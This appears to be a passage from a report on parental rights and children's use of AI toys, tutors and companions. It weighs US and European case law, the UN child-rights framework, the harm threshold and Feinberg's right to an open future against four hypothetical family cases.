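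Lower courts have begun to follow. *Federal Court Revives Parents’ First Amendment Challenge to Michigan School’s Transgender Policy* (Coleman, 2026) reports that a federal court reinstated a free exercise claim it had dismissed a year earlier, because *Mirabelli* suggested that the dismissal was wrong. Scholars are less sure what the rulings mean. *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents* (Keaveney, 2026) argues that *Mirabelli* makes both clauses more uncertain. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor’s Unanswered Questions*, 2026), the law professor L. Joe Dunman points out that *Mahmoud* rested the parental right on free exercise alone and drew it from a small group of the Court's own decisions. All of these disputes concern what public schools do, so they do not establish that parents may educate their children without schools.

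### Three claims about AI

Suppose the parents in case D, whose tutor teaches one creed as true, live in a state that requires every child to attend a school with human teachers. They say their faith forbids sending their child to such a school and that the tutor should replace school entirely. Homeschooling rules often allow this arrangement, and the parents would need a constitutional exemption only if their state's law did not.

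The parents would first have to prove that ordinary schooling interferes substantially and systemically with their child's religious development. Otherwise *Smith* would apply, and the state would need only a rational basis for its law. Proving it would subject the law to strict scrutiny, but the parents would probably still lose if they wanted no schooling at all for a young child. The Amish children had completed eight years of school, and a state's interest in teaching a seven-year-old to read is much stronger than its interest in requiring a year or two of high school.

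The parents' best argument is that the tutor teaches arithmetic well and the state can test the child, because courts applying strict scrutiny consider whether a less restrictive rule would work. But in *Yoder* the Court examined whether the Amish alternative was adequate, and the Amish could point to generations of self-supporting adults. Children taught by a language model since first grade have not yet been followed into adulthood. Burger's remark about "progressive" methods would also count against the parents. They would have a better chance if they asked to exempt the child from particular lessons, or from only the last year or two of school. Courts have not decided whether good test results could make up for the lack of a track record.

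A state that banned the AI tutor because of the creed it teaches would be in a much weaker position. Its law would not be neutral towards religion, so courts would apply strict scrutiny regardless of what the parents could prove about schooling.

The parents in case B, who chose an AI tutor because their nine-year-old was bored, have no religious objection to school. If their state refused to count the arrangement as schooling, the passage about Thoreau would weigh against them. Burger also wrote that where only parents' general interest in education is at stake, it is beyond dispute that a state acts reasonably in requiring attendance until 16 at a school that meets its standards. The state could probably require qualified human teachers as well. A court would most likely apply rational-basis review, and the parents would lose, even if the boy were learning more than he had in a classroom.

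*Mirabelli* gives parents without a religious claim a new argument, since it favoured such parents. But the right in that case was to take part in decisions about a child's mental health, and it is undecided whether heightened scrutiny extends to a parent's choice of teaching method. Under Barrett's test, an unwritten right must be "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The parents would describe theirs as the old right to direct a child's education, while the state would describe it as a right to replace teachers with software, which has no history. The outcome would probably depend on which description the judge accepted.

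The remaining claim concerns a law that bans companies from selling a product, as California has sought to do with chatbot toys. Parents who want the toy in case A for their four-year-old would argue that the ban interferes with their choice of how to raise her. A court would probably apply only rational-basis review, because the law takes one product off the market without limiting the parents' authority over their child, and under *Prince* a state may protect children even from activities their guardians consider a religious duty. Religious parents would do little better, because a general ban on a type of toy is neutral, and it would be hard to show that a family's faith depends on owning one.

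It could matter whether the state bans only sales to minors or all sales. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling sexual magazines to minors and noted that parents could still buy them for their children. A ban on all sales would take that choice away. The Court has not said whether the parental right includes a right to buy a particular product for a child. The manufacturer may have a better case than the family. Video game companies won *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors because games are a form of speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech too.

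### Rights against the government only

All of these rights restrict the government. Sotomayor, quoting an earlier decision, wrote in *Mahmoud* that the Free Exercise Clause concerns what the government cannot do to an individual, not what the individual can demand from it. The Fourteenth Amendment likewise restrains states, not private companies. If a company updates an AI tutor so that it contradicts the parents' religion, the parents can't sue the company for violating their constitutional rights. They would have to rely on a contract, a consumer protection law or a claim that the product was defective. The child has no constitutional claim against the parents either, because they are also private parties.

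If a public school requires the software, however, parents could bring a claim under *Mahmoud* against the district, because the school is part of the government. The district could not defend itself by arguing that a company built the tutor. The claim would be awkward to prove because a chatbot doesn't give every child the same replies. In *Mahmoud*, though, Alito let the Maryland parents rely on the county's written guidance to teachers without evidence of what had happened in any classroom. Parents might similarly rely on system instructions that tell a tutor how to answer questions about marriage or religion, if they could obtain them.

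### Compulsory schooling in Germany

The European Court of Human Rights gives parents much less room to refuse school. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education, so its text does not exclude parents whose objections are philosophical rather than religious. But the Court has allowed Germany to require almost all children to attend school.

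In *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), a Christian couple objected to parts of school education, including sex education and fairy tales with witches and dwarfs. They taught their children at home with materials from a religious institution that the state did not recognise as a school. The European Court rejected their complaint without a full hearing on the merits. It accepted Germany's aims of integrating minorities and preventing "parallel societies", and noted that the parents could still teach their religion after school and at weekends, much the same suggestion that Alito would later dismiss. The Court also doubted that young children could foresee the consequences of home education, a concern closer to Douglas's than to Burger's. *Konrad* does not oblige any country to ban homeschooling, since the Court left that choice to each country because their rules differ widely.

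*Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019) shows how far a state may go to enforce school attendance. Dirk and Petra Wunderlich kept their four children at home despite fines. A family court withdrew part of their parental authority, and in August 2013 officials placed the children in a children's home for three weeks. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the family's right to respect for family life. It accepted that officials had reason to fear the children were isolated, and it gave weight to the parents' refusal to let anyone assess the children's learning. In Germany, the parents in cases B and D could use the same AI tutors only in addition to school.

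## The best interests of the child as a limit on parents

Both the Wunderlich dispute and *Troxel* involved the best-interests standard, the rule that decisions about a child should aim at what is best for that child. German officials removed the Wunderlich children because they feared for the children's welfare. In *Troxel*, the mother won partly because a judge had overruled her on little more than his own opinion of what was good for her daughters.

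The best-interests standard has three uses, and it limits parents differently in each. Parents can treat it as an ideal to aim at when they choose a school or a toy. Judges use it to choose between parents, usually after a divorce, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its origin to such cases. Both parents have authority in these cases and the judge has to pick one plan, so a small difference can decide the case. Officials may also use the standard to justify overriding parents who agree with each other. This use is the most controversial, because an outsider can nearly always think of something better for a child than what her parents chose.

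### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

The main international source for the standard is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" for welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. Parents are not on that list. The drafters debated a stronger word, "paramount", which would have put the child's interests above all other considerations, but kept it only for adoption. Article 18 covers parents separately and provides that the child's best interests "will be their basic concern", so the treaty sets the standard as an ideal for parents and as a duty for public bodies.

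Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges states to respect parents' right to guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child", meaning that adults should direct her less as her understanding grows. Under Article 12, a child who can form a view has the right to express it on anything that affects her, and adults must give it "due weight" according to her age and maturity.

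Under Article 29, education should develop the child's abilities "to their fullest potential", teach respect for the child's parents and culture, and prepare the child for "responsible life in a free society" in a spirit that includes tolerance. The article doesn't require a human teacher, but it lets the state set minimum standards. The creed tutor in case D fits the aim of respect for the family's values but fits poorly with the aim of tolerance, since its instructions steer the child away from what other people believe.

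The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but has never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American courts. American judges apply the best-interests standard under state law instead, within the constitutional limits that *Troxel* set.

### General comments and UNICEF's guidance

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, whose 18 experts monitor the Convention, publishes general comments on how to interpret it. These do not bind governments, but courts and officials often rely on them. *General comment No. 14* (2013) treats best interests as a right of the child, a principle for interpreting unclear laws and a rule of procedure. The rule of procedure requires an authority to estimate how a decision will affect the child and explain how it weighed the child's interests against others. The Committee lists what to consider, including the child's views, identity, family ties, safety,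 health and education, but deliberately does not rank these.

Parents don't have to follow this procedure, but their everyday decisions "must also respect and reflect" the child's best interests. The Committee accepts separating a child from her parents only as a last resort, when no less intrusive measure would protect her.

As the child matures, the Committee expects parents to replace direction with reminders and advice, and later with an exchange between equals. English law went further in the *Gillick* case (1985), about contraceptive advice for girls under 16. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child understands enough to make up her own mind on the matter. On this approach, the fourteen-year-old in case C should have a large say in whether she keeps her chatbot and on what terms. A nine-year-old can explain why he likes or hates his lessons, and his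 parents should take that seriously, though they are not obliged to do what he wants. Even a four-year-old has a view in the Committee's sense, which she can express by repeatedly pushing the toy away.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child consulted 709 children in 28 countries for its *General comment No. 25* (2021), which covers technology, including AI and robotics. Two of its recommendations to governments apply directly to the example cases. The first is that digital devices should not replace in-person contact between children and their parents or other children, and that the earliest years may call for precautions. The second is that states should make sure technology "does not undermine in-person education". The Committee wrote both before parents could buy a toy that improvises conversation.

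UN bodies have since tried to fill the gap. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, accepts that General Comment 25 covers AI but calls for further guidance. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, signed it on 19 January 2026 (IPU, 2026). UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* sets ten requirements for AI that affects children, including safety, privacy, transparency and support for the child's best interests and development. The December 2025 update added material on AI companions. However, the guidance is for governments and companies, and a parent deciding whether to buy the toy in case A would have to work out most of the answer alone.

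### Indeterminacy

In *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975), the American law professor Robert Mnookin made the best-known objection to the best-interests standard. He argued that judges usually can't predict how a particular child will fare in one home or the other, and that society doesn't agree on what counts as faring well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a fully rational decision would require knowing the options, the possible results of each, and how probable and how good or bad those results would be.

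Case B shows that better predictions would not be enough to determine the boy's best interests. Even if his parents knew that the AI tutor would make him a stronger mathematician and a lonelier teenager, they would still need to decide whether the gain in mathematics was worth the added loneliness. The best-interests standard provides no way to weigh one against the other.

One reply is that nearly all legal and political decisions involve this kind of uncertainty. This is a good reply in a custody dispute, where the judge has to send the child somewhere, but a weaker one when officials want to override two parents who agree. The officials can leave the family alone, and not knowing what is best for the child is a reason to do so.

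Another reply is to consider what the child would choose for herself as a rational adult, instead of what is good for her. John Rawls defended a version of this. But her upbringing helps determine which adult she becomes. In the encyclopedia's example, a child could grow into a footballer who is glad that nobody made him practise the violin, or into a violinist who is glad that somebody did. Similarly, an adult whom the tutor in case D taught well may be sincerely grateful for the creed, but that gratitude would be poor evidence that the parents chose rightly. Feinberg's argument concerns whether the child had a separate claim to be able to choose otherwise.

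### Excessive demands and the rest of the family

Because "best" is a superlative, the standard taken literally would require parents to find the best doctors and schools whatever the cost, and to spend every waking minute on one child while neglecting her siblings. The parents in case A bought the toy because they have to work. If only the girl's interests counted, it would be hard to explain why their jobs or exhaustion should matter except through their effect on her.

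Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock answered this objection in *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book on making decisions for people who cannot decide for themselves. They separated principles for guiding a decision-maker from principles for when others may interfere. Best interests is a guiding principle, and even as a guide it is an ideal that parents may balance against their duties to other children and their own reasonable interests. A parent's failure to meet that ideal does not by itself give the state a reason to step in.

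This reply defends the standard by weakening it, and people disagree about how much to weaken it. The Stanford entry would give the interests of affected adults at least equal consideration. The Committee holds that the child's interests must carry more weight than others, since children are less able to argue for themselves. Its stricter rule is easier to accept for courts than for parents, because the Committee is mainly instructing public authorities, which have no family life of their own to protect.

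### The harm threshold

Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician and bioethicist, proposed the harm threshold as an alternative to the best interests test for overriding parents in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004). Under this test, outsiders may override a parent only when the parent's choice puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. The harm must also be imminent, and the intervention must be necessary, likely to work and worth its burdens. No less intrusive option should be available. The state should be willing to do the same in every similar case, and most parents should be able to agree that it acted reasonably.

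This test is attractive because people who disagree about the best upbringing can often agree on a terrible one. In *Harm Is All You Need?* (2016), Giles Birchley doubted that it is as useful as it seems. He looked at English law, which already requires significant harm before a court may take a child from her parents. He found that judges disliked using the word "harm" about loving parents who were merely mistaken, and that they reached different answers in similar cases. Johan Bester, in *The Harm Principle Cannot Replace the Best Interest Standard* (2018), objected that adults owe a child much more than avoiding serious harm.

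Bester's point is correct, but it matters little if the harm threshold governs only intervention and parents still aim for the child's best interests. Birchley's objection is more serious, especially for AI, because parents who buy these products usually mean well. Still, "harm" only has to separate the clearly bad cases from the rest, and a vague threshold can do that well enough if officials don't intervene in borderline cases.

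### The ideal and the threshold in cases A and B

The plush toy in case A falls short of the ideal if it keeps the girl company for hours. It is fairer to compare it with what her parents could actually arrange, such as a nursery place, a grandmother, a box of blocks, or the same toy for half an hour with an adult nearby. An unsupervised companion that sometimes says inappropriate things looks worse than most of these, though it may look better if the realistic alternative is television. The parents could settle much of this by finding out how long she uses the toy, what it replaces, whether she talks more to people or only to the toy, and whether she still comes to them when she is upset.

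None of that comes near the harm threshold. Officials would need to show, for example, that the parents left her alone with the toy when they went out, or kept giving it to her after it had told her to do something dangerous. Even then, the wrong would mostly be neglect, and a social worker could deal with the toy by asking the parents to put it away. So the parents probably ought not to use it as a companion, but the state may not intervene in the family to stop them.

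In case B it is not yet clear what the ideal requires. The boy was bored at school and may learn well from the AI tutor. He may also miss working with other children, and an adult who does none of the teaching may go months without noticing that he has misunderstood something. Moving him up a year, or using the tutor for part of the day, might suit him better than either extreme. Independent tests of his reading and mathematics after a year would help, as would knowing whether he has friends and what he wants.

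Under the harm threshold, the state should clearly leave the family alone for now. That would change if their son fell far behind in reading and the parents refused help and, as the Wunderlichs did, any outside assessment.

If the boy's parents divorced and his father wanted him back in a classroom, a judge would compare the parents' two plans. A modest advantage in friendships could decide the case, although it would never entitle the state to interfere while his parents agreed.

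### Deciding without long-term evidence

All these verdicts depend on facts that somebody could collect within a year or so, but the effects that worry people most may take longer to appear. No child has yet grown up with a toy built on a language model, and a girl who was four when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is now seven or eight. Neugnot-Cerioli observes that companies deploy these systems faster than developmental science can produce long-term evidence. Waiting for that evidence may not solve the problem either, because a study that follows today's four-year-olds to fourteen will report in about 2036 on products that are no longer sold.

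Without evidence about the long-term effects of delegating upbringing to AI, parents who follow the best-interests ideal have to guess. The harm threshold also becomes nearly impossible to meet, because a harm ten years away isn't imminent and nobody can show that it is probable. A practice could therefore be quite damaging and still not meet Diekema's threshold while the affected children were growing up.

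**Precaution** means holding back until there is good evidence of safety. General Comment 14 tells decision-makers to consider possible future harm as well as present safety, and UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* urges governments to move from reactive to preventive regulation of chatbots and companions. Precaution is most convincing when the possible harm is hard to reverse and the benefit is easy to get another way. An AI companion for a four-year-old fits that description fairly well, since other people can talk to her. Precaution is less helpful for the nine-year-old, because years of boredom in a classroom may have lasting effects too. Holding back everywhere would also prevent researchers from learning about the effects.

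A monitored trial allows the use within limits while someone checks the results. The Committee favours reversible decisions and wants adults to review decisions as the child develops. The boy's parents could test him in September and again on a set date in the spring, ask him how he feels about the arrangement, and agree beforehand what result would mean he returns to school. Regulators could run a similar trial of a new product with a few hundred willing families.

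*Children are not test subjects* (5Rights Foundation) objects that companies are already turning children into "guinea pigs" by releasing untested systems. This is a strong objection to releasing a product to everyone and seeing what happens, but a weaker one to a small trial with consent, a comparison group and rules for stopping. UNICEF (2026) estimated from data on 10 countries that at least 20 million children had already used AI, nearly all of them presumably without anyone recording the effects. A trial still can't detect effects that appear only in adulthood, and stopping it may hurt a child who has come to love an AI toy.

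**Parental discretion** leaves the choice to each family. Parents know the child, live with the results and can change course quickly, and officials are no better at predicting what the world will be like in 2036. But parents can know that their daughter is shy without knowing how a thousand hours with an agreeable AI will affect her, and much of their information comes from the company selling it. Discretion also protects children less than usual here, because families who buy products built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

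The law will mostly leave these decisions to parents, because the harm threshold protects their discretion. Precaution suits the girl's parents better, and a monitored trial suits the boy's parents, who can measure his reading and arithmetic by next summer. His friendships are harder to measure, and he could lose some of them within a school year.

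## The right to an open future

A woman who grew up with the tutor in case D might be content with the creed it taught her, and it would then be hard to show that her parents had harmed her or acted against her interests. Joel Feinberg thought a child could have a different kind of complaint, that someone else had made a choice that was hers to make later. He set out the idea in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), which writers on genetic testing, deafness and religious schooling still cite. The philosopher Joseph Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) that most of them wrongly assume Feinberg proved the right exists.

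### Feinberg's argument

Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only adults hold others, such as the right to vote. A third group belongs mainly to children. It includes rights to food, shelter and care, which children have because they depend on adults, and what Feinberg called rights in trust. Rights in trust resemble adult freedoms, but the child can't exercise them yet. Adults can still violate them now by making it impossible for the child to exercise them later.

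Feinberg's example of a right held in trust was a two-month-old baby's right to walk down the public sidewalk. The baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate that right before he could use it. Feinberg thought that adults also hold children's future freedoms of religion, work and marriage in trust for them. He called these rights together the right to an open future.

Rights in trust don't entitle children to do as they like now. Feinberg wrote that respect for a child's future autonomy often requires "preventing his free choice now". Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, gives the example of parents who refuse to let a boy get a tattoo. He adds that a parent's right to prevent a permanent mistake doesn't include a right to impose one, so the same parents may not have him tattooed.

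Feinberg applied the idea to the Amish parents' case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Chief Justice Burger worried that the state would shape the children's religious future. Feinberg thought this worry was misplaced, because the state should aim to leave that future to the child. He also thought Burger paid little attention to the child's interest in choosing an occupation. He wrote that an education that prepares a child for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably" the others.

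Yet Feinberg accepted the result. Like Justice White, he thought that two years of school made little difference to the children but might be crucial to the survival of the Amish community. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent. If few teenagers who leave school at 14 go back, those two years may determine whether they can go to college. Dena Davis, the bioethicist who did most to develop Feinberg's idea, shares this worry. The disagreement is largely about facts. Justice Douglas's figures on departures from Amish churches show that leaving was possible, but not what work those who left could get.

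Feinberg also had to answer a puzzle about the self. An adult needs a self to determine her own life, but her upbringing helped to make that self, and she could not have made it without already having one. The same problem arises if parents aim at the child's fulfilment, because what will fulfil her depends partly on the interests they encourage.

Feinberg replied that both halves of the puzzle are exaggerated. No child is ever wholly unformed, since heredity and early surroundings give her leanings before anyone begins to educate her, and she can make some choices before her character is fully formed. At each stage she contributes a little more to the person she becomes. Parents respect her self-determination by responding to those contributions and letting her contribute more as she grows.

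This answers the charge that self-determination is impossible. It also answers a common objection, made by the political theorist William Galston, that the open future is implausible because families can't help shaping their children. Feinberg never denied that they do. Murdoch (2014) points out in *Re-defining an Open Future* that he expected parents to make "every reasonable effort" to pass on their values by example and teaching.

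His reply is less useful as advice. He concluded that parents should mostly follow the child's early leanings, but Millum objects that a lazy child still benefits from exercise and a shy one from practising how to talk to people. This objection applies to AI tutors too. Software that notices a boy's love of dinosaurs and fills his reading with them follows his leanings more closely than a teacher with 25 pupils could. He may enjoy it and learn to read faster, but somebody still has to introduce him to subjects he doesn't know he might like.

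### Three readings

Feinberg described the right in different ways. In one passage he wanted children to reach adulthood with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". In another he objected only to closing "certain key options". Millum distinguishes strong, moderate and weak interpretations, which this report calls the maximal, fair-range and capacity readings. On the maximal reading, adults must keep as many options open as they can. On the fair-range reading, they must leave the child a reasonable range of worthwhile options and the skills to pursue them. On the capacity reading, they need only make sure that she becomes able to think about how to live and to decide for herself.

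On the maximal reading, parents have a reason to pay for piano lessons, because a child who never touches a piano before 18 is unlikely to become a concert pianist. They have the same reason to pay for violin, gymnastics and chess, but each hour spent on one is unavailable for the others. Even a weaker rule, that parents must not close options, would be too strict. Millum imagines a mother, Shamina, who takes a better job in another city, where her musical son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons. She has closed an option, but it is hard to believe that she has violated his rights.

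On the fair-range reading, parents need not teach a child the piano if he has other things to become good at. Forcing him to practise four hours a day would count against them if he lost his friends and fell behind at school. The capacity reading has almost no bearing on piano lessons, since people can think for themselves without being able to play.

Suppose strictly religious parents keep out most secular entertainment and expect their children to marry within the faith. On the maximal reading, they close options, but so do less religious parents. In another of Millum's examples, a father called Graeme refuses to have his baby baptised into a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. His daughter can never join, so on this reading Graeme has wronged her.

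On the fair-range reading, much depends on schooling. The legal scholar Scott Altman, in *Reinterpreting the Right to an Open Future* (2017), discusses ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities that deny boys a secular education beyond elementary level. A grown son who wants a career outside the community can't easily get one. Equally strict parents who send their sons to a school that teaches mathematics and science leave them a much fairer range of options. On the capacity reading, what happens when a child asks a difficult question matters more. A very strict home can still leave him able to choose if he gets an honest answer, but probably won't if he learns that asking brings punishment.

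**Case D.** The creed tutor closes no option legally, because an adult may change religion. In practice, a person is less likely to take up a belief she has met only in brief, discouraging answers. But children brought up without a creed may also be less likely to become devout, so the maximal reading gives little help in choosing between the two upbringings. The tutor does better than one might expect on the fair-range reading, because it teaches arithmetic well, which keeps many careers possible, and the child may meet other beliefs through friends, relatives or a library.

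The tutor does worst under the capacity reading. Judging a rival view takes practice, and the tutor gives the child none. Since she can't see its instructions, she also can't allow for what it leaves out. These problems matter less when she is six, since a parent would probably answer the same questions briefly too, but by sixteen they may be the main problem with the arrangement.

### The step from the adult's rights to the child's

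Millum reconstructs the argument that Feinberg seems to have had in mind roughly as follows:

1. Adults have rights to make certain choices for themselves.
2. Nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification.
3. Children will have the same rights if they grow into autonomous adults.
4. So once a child has grown up, nobody may make those choices for her without a very strong justification.
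5. So nobody may make them for her now without a very strong justification.

Millum rejects the last step. He argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A baby hasn't decided anything, so it has no autonomy to respect yet.

The pen example isn't conclusive, because Bailu doesn't destroy anything that Amitabh will need for a later decision. A trustee who spends a ten-year-old's inheritance wrongs her, although she couldn't have spent it herself at ten. Feinberg's defenders can say that parents likewise hold a child's future choices in trust. But the terms of a trust state what the trustee holds. Feinberg had to show which options parents hold for their children, and his examples don't do that.

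In the sidewalk example, cutting off a baby's legs violates his existing right not to be injured. It also takes away his capacity to walk, not just some of the places he might walk to. Davis's example of sterilizing a child likewise involves both an injury and the loss of a capacity. Millum notes that the right to own property doesn't entitle anyone to a particular house. Similarly, a child's right to develop the capacity to choose doesn't show that she has a right to any particular set of options.

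### Whether options can be counted

In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), the philosopher Claudia Mills questioned whether parents can keep a child's future open and whether they should want to. Every upbringing closes some options, and there is no neutral way to count them. Music could count as one option, or piano, violin and sitar could count as three. A secular parent may see two strict churches as nearly the same choice, while the churches' members believe that the difference decides who is saved. To say that one childhood leaves more options open than another, people have to decide which differences matter, and that depends on their values.

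The philosopher Frank Dietrich applies a similar point to the Amish. He agrees that the majority culture gives young adults many more options than a traditional religious community does, but it doesn't include all the options the Amish have. A teenager who spends those years in high school may lose the chance to grow fully into the farming community. Dietrich concludes that a state can't pursue the greatest possible set of options while remaining neutral about what makes a life good. It has to rely on perfectionist liberalism, the view that the state may promote an ideal of the good life, in this case an autonomous one. Dietrich thinks this view has troubling implications, so he would have the state largely leave fundamentalist communities to educate their own children.

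Altman offers a way around this. He bases the right on authenticity instead of autonomy, because people who don't value autonomy can still value authenticity. A devout father may not care whether his son considers many ways of life, but he may well want his son's faith to be sincere, which is doubtful if the son keeps it only because he can't earn a living elsewhere. This argument won't persuade a community that cares more about correct practice than sincerity, but it would let a state defend a basic secular education without telling believers that an autonomous life is best.

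Mianna Lotz replied to Mills in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006). She argued that parents have a duty to help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and a duty to develop the child's ability to find information, reflect critically and reach her own conclusions. This answers much of Mills's objection, since parents can close many options without failing in either duty, and nobody has to count the options that remain. It only partly answers Dietrich, because somebody still has to judge which options are valuable, though people who disagree about the best life can often agree that a particular child has too few choices.

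Millum finds a view like Lotz's plausible but objects that it reverses the order of Feinberg's argument. Feinberg promised to start from adult freedoms, on which people mostly agree, and work out from them what adults owe children. On the fair-range reading, we must decide what adults owe children before we can say how open a future children are entitled to, and calling that conclusion a right adds nothing to the reasons for it.

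Millum (2025) goes further in a later article, *No right to an open future*, and argues that the right doesn't exist as a distinct right. He thinks every justified claim made in its name can rest on the child's interests or on some other right that few people dispute. One of his examples is genetic testing for diseases that appear only in adulthood. Parents who want to test a healthy ten-year-old could ask whether the result would help her now, whether it would frighten her and whether she might later prefer not to know. Once they have weighed those questions, it is hard to see what an appeal to her open future would add.

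Millum is right that the phrase "a right to an open future" can't settle what parents owe their children. Whether the right is redundant depends on what counts as an interest. If a child's interests consist only in how well her life goes, they don't cover the complaint that the contented woman in case D might have. But Millum accepts that children have a claim to become capable of choosing, and he thinks most philosophers do too. Much of Feinberg's view therefore survives these criticisms. A child has a strong claim that adults not damage her capacity to choose, and a weaker interest in a fair range of options, which parents may weigh against their money, their beliefs and the needs of her siblings.

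### The reversibility test

Davis's work suggests a way to decide how much weight to give that interest. According to Darby, Davis argues that parents should leave a child the widest choice when a decision is irreversible or can wait until the child is old enough to make it. A man brought up as a secular Jew can become a Roman Catholic, though the change may never be complete, but a child whose parents made sure she was born deaf can't choose to have been born hearing. The Royal Dutch Medical Association drew a similar line between baptism, which leaves no irreversible mark on the body, and circumcision, which does.

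The test is less decisive for education, because parents can't wait until a girl is eighteen to decide whether to teach her to read. Many effects can also be reversed only with difficulty. An adult can finish high school at thirty, but she may have to do it at night after work, while raising children. So it is more useful to ask how much time and effort undoing a choice would take, and whether the grown child is likely to manage it.

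Applied to AI, the test gives different answers for different effects.

**Lost skills.** A child who has a chatbot write his essays may never learn to write a good one. Whether that closes an option depends on the skill. Few careers now require long division by hand, but Millum notes that some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood. Speaking a second language like a native is probably one of them. Other skills are part of the capacity to choose. Someone who can't follow a long argument or notice a weak one will find it harder to judge a religion, a contract or a politician. Most of these losses can be reversed if somebody notices them within a year or two, but they become harder to reverse with each school year. The parents in case B can watch for them by having their son write and solve problems without the tutor.

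Millum points out that adults have no right against others shaping their preferences, so parents don't violate a right in trust merely by teaching a creed. *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl 2025) describes the stricter view of the political philosopher Matthew Clayton, who thinks parents should stay neutral between religions and other comprehensive views of life out of respect for the adult the child will become. This seems too strict, partly because it is difficult to share a life with a child while hiding the beliefs one lives by.

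How the parents do the shaping matters more. In Millum's example, it is fine to persuade a man to drink less whisky by showing him the cancer statistics, but not to hypnotise him without his consent. Case D is somewhere between the two, because the tutor gives reasons for the creed but hides the fact that somebody chose which reasons the child would hear. Over several years, with few other influences in the child's life, this could weaken her capacity to choose, even if it closed off none of her options.

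Parents can cause a similar narrowing without meaning to. Neugnot-Cerioli wants products to encourage reflection and represent uncertainty honestly, and warns against "affirmation loops" in which the system keeps agreeing with a young user. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), the Canadian government's foresight body, describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI companions choose or generate most of a young person's media, and subcultures become more personal and more political as a result. People do change their beliefs in adulthood, so narrowing is usually reversible, but not entirely. Millum gives the example of racial prejudice learned early, which can still influence someone who has long since rejected it.

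**Lasting data records.** An AI companion that stores a fourteen-year-old's conversations can take away a decision adults normally make for themselves, which is whom to tell about their worst years. It can do this without weakening her capacity to choose. A leak could also lose her a job or a friendship. Deleting the record reverses the effect only if nobody has copied it, and she may be unable to find out. Feinberg's idea of a right in trust applies most clearly to this effect, because storage can be irreversible and is seldom necessary. As with genetic testing, the decision can nearly always wait. Parents can choose a product that keeps nothing, and she can start keeping records at eighteen if she wants to.

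**Dependence on one provider.** Some companion apps send unprompted messages and use remembered conversations to shape later ones, according to UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms*. The longer the girl in case C talks to her character, the more she would lose by switching to another company's product. The company can also change or withdraw the character at any time, as families who owned a Moxie robot discovered. This dependence doesn't close any important option in adult life, because she can stop talking to the character, although stopping may be painful.

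Her reliance on the character becomes more serious if she consults it before every decision, because she may then get little practice in deciding. A person can depend on a parent or a best friend in the same way, but a friend gets tired, disagrees, and has other things to do. Her parents could find out how dependent she is by agreeing with her on two weeks without the app. If she manages well, there is little to reverse, but if she can't choose her classes without it, they have found the problem while she still lives at home.

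### When withholding AI closes options

Parents who keep AI away from a child are also making a choice for her. They resemble the Amish parents in that a girl who never uses these tools might reach adulthood without skills that employers expect, but the resemblance is limited because learning to use AI can usually wait. Nearly all the adults who now use chatbots at work learned to do so after 2022, many of them in middle age, and the products a ten-year-old learns today will probably be gone by the time she applies for a job. By Davis's test, parents who refuse a four-year-old the toy in case A close off almost none of her future options.

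Some benefits of AI are harder to postpone. Suppose a fifteen-year-old wants to be an engineer and her school has no physics teacher. If her parents can't afford a human tutor and refuse to let her use a good AI tutor, she may miss the courses she needs for an engineering degree. She could take them later, but with the same difficulties as anyone who returns to school as an adult. The case for allowing AI is stronger still for a child who can't speak but could communicate through a device that uses AI, because if she has no way to communicate, she loses years of language and friendship that she can't get back. In either case, parents who withhold the tool narrow the child's options more than most parents who allow it.

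Withholding can also interfere with a choice that the child is already able to make. Lotz discusses a child of atheist parents who wants to attend a church meeting, and argues that the right to an open future forbids them to stop him. Millum reaches the same conclusion without appealing to that right, on the grounds that a child who can partly think for himself deserves some respect for what he wants now. If the sixteen-year-old in case D asks to use an ordinary chatbot to read about other religions, the parents have a strong reason to agree whether or not there is a right to an open future, and they would have the same reason if the request were for a library card.

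## AI-first schools and homeschooling without human teachers

The fifteen-year-old with no physics teacher would use an AI tutor alongside ordinary school. In case B, the tutor replaces most of the nine-year-old's schooling. His parents need to know whether he will have real choices at eighteen if software has taught him nearly everything, and that depends on what an education has to give a child.

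### What later choices require

An open future depends partly on knowledge, because a child can't want a career or weigh a religion they have barely heard of. Schools teach history and literature partly for this reason, although many pupils see no use for them at the time.

To choose for himself, a child also needs skills such as following an argument, and he needs to be able to use them without help. As an adult he will probably have software to help him, but he will have to judge whether its answers are right, and someone who has only ever reasoned with its help is poorly prepared to do that.

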